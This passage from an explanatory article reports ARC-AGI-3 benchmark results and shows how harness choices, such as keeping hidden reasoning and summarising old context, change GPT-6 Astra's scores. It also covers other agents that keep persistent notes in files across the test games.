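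ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they solved. In the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. In its notes, Astra used its own compact code to record the positions of objects, what each control did and the planned order of moves.

### What the setup gap shows

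The two scores for the same model come from different *harnesses*, the software that passes information between the model and the game. OpenAI examined the standard harness in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. After each action, the harness deleted the model's hidden reasoning and kept only the moves and short visible notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest entries. The model therefore had to work out the game again at almost every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

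ARC Prize then ran GPT-6 Astra at every effort level with both harnesses. The "provider adapter" keeps the hidden reasoning and summarises long records the way OpenAI intended.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

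With the standard harness, more effort raises scores a great deal, though each further increase adds less. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes such flattening as typical. With the adapter, effort barely changes the scores, at least partly because they cannot go much higher.

Oddly, low reasoning effort did worse than none in the standard harness. ARC Prize does not explain why, but the instructions suggest a possible reason. They tell the model that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn. With reasoning switched off, the model can only think in its reply, so its thinking is kept. At low effort, some of that thinking probably moves into the hidden chain of thought, which the harness deletes.

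Retained reasoning also cannot explain the whole gap. At the setting "none", the adapter still raises the score by 61.5 points. If that setting really produces no hidden reasoning, the adapter has none to keep, so this gain must come from other features, perhaps the summaries. ARC Prize did not test retained reasoning and summaries separately.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. The headline goes too far, because the adapter contains no information about the games and cannot solve anything itself, but only preserves what the model has already worked out. People who took the test remembered their own reasoning from one move to the next, so in this respect the adapter is closer than the standard harness to the conditions they had.

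Other harnesses contain strategies for the games. The foundation reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The designers' knowledge helped on one kind of game but did not carry over to the other.

ARC Prize defended the standard harness because it treats every company's models alike, The Decoder reported. ARC Prize also holds that a generally intelligent system should decide for itself which notes to keep. The standard score therefore measures reasoning and note-taking together, while the adapted score measures reasoning when the software handles memory. ARC Prize now publishes both, and the gap between them is a reason to interpret low scores cautiously. In March 2026, a score below 1% looked like an inability to learn new games, but part of it may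 have come from how the test handled the model's memory.

A model can also keep its own record if the software gives it somewhere to write. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in the 2026 ARC Prize competition that used an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to run on limited hardware without internet access. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent tested a guess about the rules with a few actions, then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files that outlasted its context window. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, so the system learned about each game only through its context and files. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, and a related system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry on ARC-AGI-2's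 private puzzles scored 91.25%, up from 24% a year earlier.
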